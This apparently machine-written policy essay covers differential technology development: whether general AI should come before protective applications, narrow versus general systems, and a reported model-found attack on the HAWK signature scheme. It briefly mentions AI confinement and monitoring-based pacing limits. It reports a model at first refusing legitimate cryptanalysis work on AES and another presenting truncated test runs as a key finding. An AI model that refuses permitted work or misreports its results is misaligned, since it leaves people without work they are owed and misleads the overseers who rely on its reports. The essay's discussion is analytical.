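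IFP acknowledges that the security applications are dual-use and that no law of economics or computer science guarantees defence will keep pace with attack. It therefore looks for projects that favour defenders by design. Hardening code does this better than searching for flaws, because an attacker can use a list of flaws but gains nothing once they have been removed.

Treaty enforcement is harder to redesign in this way, since nobody can correct an agreement that nobody can break. A time limit would reduce the danger. Two countries could let an AI system enforce a treaty that would lapse after ten years unless they renewed it. This would give them most of the trust they wanted and a chance to undo a mistake.

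## Whether the lists assume that general AI capability comes first

People who list protective technologies differ on where general AI capability belongs in the order of development, and they rarely state their assumptions. Most of their recommendations follow from one of these four.

| Assumption | Who makes it | What a funder should do |
|---|---|---|
| General capability is itself the protection | Bostrom, 2002 | Help superintelligence arrive early |
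| Safety methods must come before powerful AI | Muehlhauser and Salamon; Sandberg | Speed up safety research relative to capability research |
| Protective applications become possible as general models improve | Forethought | Shorten the delay before people use each new model for protection |
| The protection needs no advanced AI | Most biosecurity lists | Start now |

In one section of his 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended both vaccines, which need no AI, and an early superintelligence.

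### Superintelligence as the protection

Bostrom gave three reasons for wanting superintelligence early. Waiting would not avoid its dangers, which "we will have to face at some point no matter what". Superintelligence could reduce other risks by advising on policy and by speeding up nanotechnology, so that people would spend less time exposed to dangerous replicators without a defence. Developing nanotechnology first would not help much, because it would do little to make superintelligence safer.

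He allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy a human mind into a computer, which he called uploading. Anyone who thought it important to reach superintelligence through uploads instead of AI might therefore want nanotechnology first.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe no matter when it arrives, and that nanotechnology has a 10% chance, which a superintelligence would cut to 2%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.98, or about 78%.

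But the 20% risk from superintelligence may not stay fixed. Hurrying leaves less time for safety work, so delay can reduce the risk even if people must face it eventually. If hurrying raises the risk above about 26.5%, building superintelligence first no longer has an advantage.

Nielsen objects to a different step, the claim that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period. He thinks this is "not obvious at all", because superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, which would make things worse. In the example, if superintelligence raised the risk from nanotechnology from 10% to 15%, building it first would lower the chance of survival to 68%.

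His objection is too strong if "more" refers only to speed. Suppose dangerous replicators are ten years away and the defence against them is twenty. If a superintelligence made work on replicators ten times as fast and work on the defence four times as fast, replicators would arrive in one year and the defence in five. Attackers would get more help, but the unprotected period would fall from ten years to four. It would grow only if defensive work became less than about 1.8 times as fast. The objection is much stronger if superintelligence lets attackers design weapons that are harder to defend against, because a defence that arrives sooner might then be inadequate.

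Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential development. He wonders whether this judgment depends on which danger people are discussing, since in 2002 many worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence. But he is gradually coming to think it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection "may be absolutely essential", which he finds unsettling.

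These remarks are compatible, because superintelligence could be necessary to defend against some weapons and also be the reason those weapons exist. Much would depend on how long only the defenders had it. Nielsen observes that tiny teams can often outperform a leading AI system a few years after its release, so the defenders' lead might last only a few years.

Sandberg reports a more cautious version of the argument, which holds that moving to a world with advanced AI is risky, but so is remaining vulnerable to everything else. This is a reason for an approach that is "cautious but speedy". He describes the argument as widely debated and adds that there may be risks even a superintelligence cannot handle, and that its existence may create new ones. He points out that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals, but their own inventions still surprise them.

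### Safety before powerful AI

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted safety research to outpace capability research. A LessWrong article on their proposal lists faster computers, better algorithms, larger datasets and advances in neuroscience as increasing risk unless people combine them with safety work. It lists computer security, ways of confining an AI and methods for giving it friendly goals as reducing risk.

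Sandberg agrees that a method of making AI safe should come before powerful AI, and he thinks disaster would be likely otherwise. He doesn't expect people to give up AI, because it is so desirable. He is also less hopeful about confinement than the LessWrong article. Factories can keep people away from industrial robots, but self-driving cars have to share the road with people. He considers it far more feasible to shape a system's goals than to confine a system that behaves badly.

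This assumption applies to methods that make AI itself safe. It doesn't imply that every protective technology on a list must come before powerful AI. A tool for negotiating treaties, for instance, could be useful whenever it arrived.

In late 2026 two companies began discussing how to put the principle into practice. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains the proposal, under which each developer would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

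That would replace one long race between safety and capability with a series of shorter ones. Safety methods would only have to be good enough for the next step, which is more realistic than solving the whole problem in advance. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response. He is eager to work on shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

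Limits of this kind bind only the developers who accept them. Nielsen makes a similar point about safety methods in general: even if one group builds an AI that respects human values, its enemies may build one that does not. Safety methods therefore have to be developed before powerful AI and be cheap and well known enough for most developers to use.

### Applications that wait for better models

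Forethought hopes that good preparation will make protective abilities available "as soon as underlying AI progress supports them". On this view, general capability still comes first and sets the earliest date for each application. A funder can only shorten the delay after that date, perhaps from months to days.

The earliest date is not completely fixed. Forethought notes that current models often do better when they use more computing power on a problem. A funder who pays for that extra computation may get results from today's model that most users will not see until the next one.

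Pachocki gives a reason to expect applications to depend on general progress. He writes that modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data, even though from a distance they can look like separate techniques for separate abilities. If so, a tool that spots disease outbreaks and a tool that helps someone cause one may both improve whenever a developer trains a better base model.

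People might still influence which kind of general AI comes first. Forethought calls this "differential paradigm development". For example, a developer can build an agent by putting software around a language model or by training the whole agent end to end. Forethought considers the language-model agent more transparent, which would make safety techniques easier to apply. Supporting it early could have lasting effects, because later developers tend to build on what already works.

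This has considerable drawbacks, since one approach may become dominant whatever funders do, rich companies can outspend them, and work on the foundations of AI may speed up the whole field more than work on a single application would. Still, it gives a funder who accepts that general capability will come first an option besides preparing for it.

### Protection without advanced AI

Most of the biosecurity entries, such as masks, cleanrooms and food stockpiles, do not depend on any assumption about AI and are worth having regardless of when superintelligence arrives. The same is true of several measures that Bostrom recommended in 2002 alongside superintelligence, including stockpiling antidotes, rehearsing emergency quarantines and surveying for asteroids that might hit the Earth.

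A protection that people can build without AI may still need AI to keep working. A program that screens DNA for known pathogens is simple to make, but it could eventually miss AI-designed sequences that look too unfamiliar. Human mathematicians developed post-quantum encryption, and people are now using AI to look for weaknesses in it. Masks are less vulnerable because advances in AI don't help particles pass through a good filter.

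Faster AI progress also makes these physical protections more urgent, because a better model can reduce the time an attacker needs to plan much more than the time a factory needs to make 100 million masks.

### Which applications a narrow system could serve

It is harder to tell whether the AI applications on the lists require general AI capability first. Whether a narrow system could serve an application depends partly on how easily people can check its output, how many fields of knowledge it needs, and how long it must work on one problem without supervision.

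When results are easy to check, developers can train a system on its own successes and failures, and users can trust it without understanding it. A task within one field needs training data from only that field. A short task doesn't require the system to make plans and notice when they are failing. Forethought similarly recommends automating tasks that are self-contained, have clear inputs and outputs, and are common enough to be worth the effort.

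The answers below for Forethought's nine applications are rough, and several applications contain both easy and hard tasks.

| Application | Cheap to check? | Fields needed | Time on one problem | Could a narrow system do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen monitoring | Yes, with planted samples | One or two | Seconds to hours | Mostly |
| Information security | Yes for single flaws, no for a whole system | Few | Minutes to days | Partly |
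| Treaty verification and enforcement | Partly, with staged violations | Few to verify, many to enforce | Hours to verify, years to enforce | Verification only |
| Structured transparency | Partly, with staged violations | Several | Minutes to days | Partly |
| Negotiation | Partly, since each side can refuse | Several | Hours to weeks | Only with fixed terms |
| Forecasting | Yes, for short-run questions | Many | Minutes to hours | One kind of question at a time |
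| Collective epistemics | Yes for simple facts, no for misleading emphasis | Many | Minutes to hours | Only simple checks |
| Automated AI safety research | Seldom | Several | Days to months | Only small parts |
| Philosophy | No | Many | Unclear | No |

Pathogen monitoring suits a narrow system best. A program that screens DNA orders may run all year, but each decision takes moments, and testers can check the program by placing dangerous orders. Banks' fraud detectors and email providers' spam filters work in much the same way. They protected people for years before general models existed, and neither is useful outside its own task.

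A narrow system can still be dangerous within its own field. The model that scientists trained on bacteriophage genomes could design working viruses, even though it could not do unrelated tasks such as writing a business plan. Narrowness limits how far a project advances AI in general, but it does not by itself prevent misuse.

Treaty verification is also a fairly promising use for narrow systems. A program that counts missile launchers in satellite photographs needs to recognise only a few kinds of object, and inspectors can test it on sites they already know. Enforcing a treaty with a narrow system would be much harder, because the system would have to interpret events that nobody foresaw at the signing.

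Structured transparency means answering a question about private data without revealing the rest. Whether it requires general AI capability first depends on the question. A narrow detector could report whether a laboratory holds one forbidden material, but deciding whether an unfamiliar project is really a weapon might take knowledge of chemistry, engineering and the people involved.

If two countries are bargaining over quantities, such as numbers of inspections and warheads, ordinary optimisation software can search for a deal that both prefer. But it needs each side's preferences as input, and working those out from long, evasive conversations calls for a general model.

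Weather models are the best example of narrow forecasting systems. They give people time to prepare for storms but can't predict an election. Forethought wants forecasting that covers politics, technology and much else, and the bots that compete in forecasting tournaments rely on general language models. Similarly, narrow programs can search software for one known type of flaw, but the jump in performance at finding flaws since 2025 came from general models.

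These examples show that narrow systems can protect people, but not that they would outperform the best general models at the same tasks. The two also work together. For example, a general model might write a small screening program that people could inspect and run without the model. Creating the program would require general capability, but a laboratory using it would never have to give a powerful model access to its orders.

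### How a general model helped before deployment

HAWK was a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Its designers included Leo Ducas, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as the work of an international team. It had reached the third round of a NIST competition after two years of expert review.

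In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, had found a much better attack on a cryptographic scheme. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

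The security of HAWK depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack if anyone could find it efficiently, and Mythos found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

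Larger keys remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the original level of security but removed many of HAWK's advantages over its rivals. Its developers withdrew it, as the French trade site Developpez.com reported in *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*.

This is a good example of general capability improving a protective technology at the right time, because nobody relied on HAWK yet and so nobody had to replace it. It also supports Forethought's view that applications follow general progress, since Anthropic reports that a year earlier its models could not break even the most basic ciphers. But human reviewers can do this work too. In an earlier round of the NIST effort, they showed that a laptop could break a candidate called SIKE in an hour.

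The HAWK attack also shows how easy checking can make up for long unsupervised work, since anyone could run the attack and see whether it recovered the key. The second result in the announcement was an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. It was 200 to 800 times as fast as the best previous attack but still needed far too much computation to run. Mythos found it in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), an outside cryptography blogger considered the two results very different in quality.

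A researcher also had to keep telling the model to look for something new, because it first declined to work on AES on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A defender who accepted that refusal would have found nothing.

The same skill works on encryption that people already use. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models also produced Anthropic's new mathematics on post-quantum encryption, which did not break the current standards. The timing was favourable with HAWK because a standards competition gives reviewers years to find flaws before deployment, and because Anthropic told the designers a month before publishing. With an old, little-studied cipher that is already in use, there is no such time to deal with flaws before users are exposed.

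### Where general models still fall short

Research is harder to hand over to AI when nobody can check the result by running it. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work, such as planning experiments and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models met 65% of the standards required of an employee's work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement.

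One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would be especially harmful in safety research. In a pilot experiment, it gave the models under test too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If an automated safety researcher did the same, it might report that a model was incapable of deception when the test had cut off the model's reply.

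*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round in November that included newer models. None of the six models met Epoch's standard, not even the two that lead its general index of capability. A high general score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job well, and anyone who wants to use a model for protection should test it on the job it would do.

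Epoch has partly handed over one task, making basic charts, to AI because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as models become good enough at each. A protective application may likewise be ready for one step of a job, such as plotting the spread of an outbreak, before it can do the rest.

AI models are still weak at inventing new AI methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to match the gains from a training technique that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants safety methods to come first, because it suggests that capability research still depends on people for some of its most important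 ideas.

Models already help a good deal when they work with people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

The task was easy to score because it only required timing a script. Much capability research is also easy to score, since it often aims to raise a test result. Safety research more often has to determine whether a reassuring test result can be trusted, which is harder to score. General progress in AI may therefore automate capability research before safety research unless people deliberately work to automate safety research, as Forethought recommends.

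### How quickly a lead could disappear

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on some of its own code along with Pachocki's proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

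If a protective application improves in step with pretraining loss, each month of delay now means missing much more progress. A public health agency whose tools are six months behind the best models would be missing as much progress as used to take about three and a half years. General models would also catch up with specialised systems sooner. A lead that would once have taken them three and a half years to close would now last six months.

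The figure may not measure usefulness so directly. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A model could therefore become much better at finding software flaws with no change in its pretraining loss. Its loss could also fall because it predicts code better, even if it got little better at detecting pathogens.

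The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) attributes it largely to OpenAI catching up after failing for two years to scale up pretraining. On this account, a model released around March 2026 put two years of accumulated research to use at once, and the company then quickly built larger ones. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but treats it as the explanation that others must improve on. If it is right, the pace should slow once the accumulated research has been used up.

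Even a temporary acceleration strengthens the case for funding datasets and preparing institutions instead of building tools around a single model.

### Whether speeding up applications speeds up general AI

A critic could accept all this and still object to paying for AI applications, because the money, talent and data might advance AI as a whole and leave less time to make it safe. For example, the LessWrong article counts large datasets as a source of risk, while Forethought advises people to collect them.

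How broadly a dataset would improve AI depends on what it contains. Labelled wastewater samples would teach a general model very little outside biology. But Forethought also suggests gathering researchers' working notes and conversations, so that future models can learn how research is done. Those records might help automate research in almost any field, including AI capability.

Forethought replies that some applications, such as negotiation tools, are too far from core AI research to affect the overall pace of AI progress much, and that funders should weigh the benefits of the others against the loss of time to prepare. It expects that some applications would still be worth it however much someone dislikes faster AI, and that going without them will do more harm as AI takes over more of the important work.

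The earlier illustrative numbers for the timing of advanced AI give a rough idea of how much spillover would be too much. Suppose advanced AI is close, with a 20% step risk that falls by about one percentage point a year. An application that halves a background hazard of 0.2% for one extra year would be worth having unless it brought advanced AI forward by more than about five weeks.

It is hard to see how a negotiation tool or a pathogen detector could do that. A grant of $10 million might transform either field but would hardly affect general AI development. The reply is therefore convincing for most of Forethought's list.

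The distinction between protective technology and general AI capability is weakest for automated safety research. In METR's pilot, participants used AI to make a training script run faster, and a team could use the faster script to train a safer model or a more capable one. An AI system that can design and run good safety experiments can probably do the same for capability experiments. Whether such a system reduces risk would depend on who has it and what they use their computing power for.

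A funder could limit the spillover by sharing the most widely useful data, such as researchers' notes, only with teams working on safety. But the companies with the strongest models are often best able to automate safety research, and they are also the most likely to use the data for other purposes.
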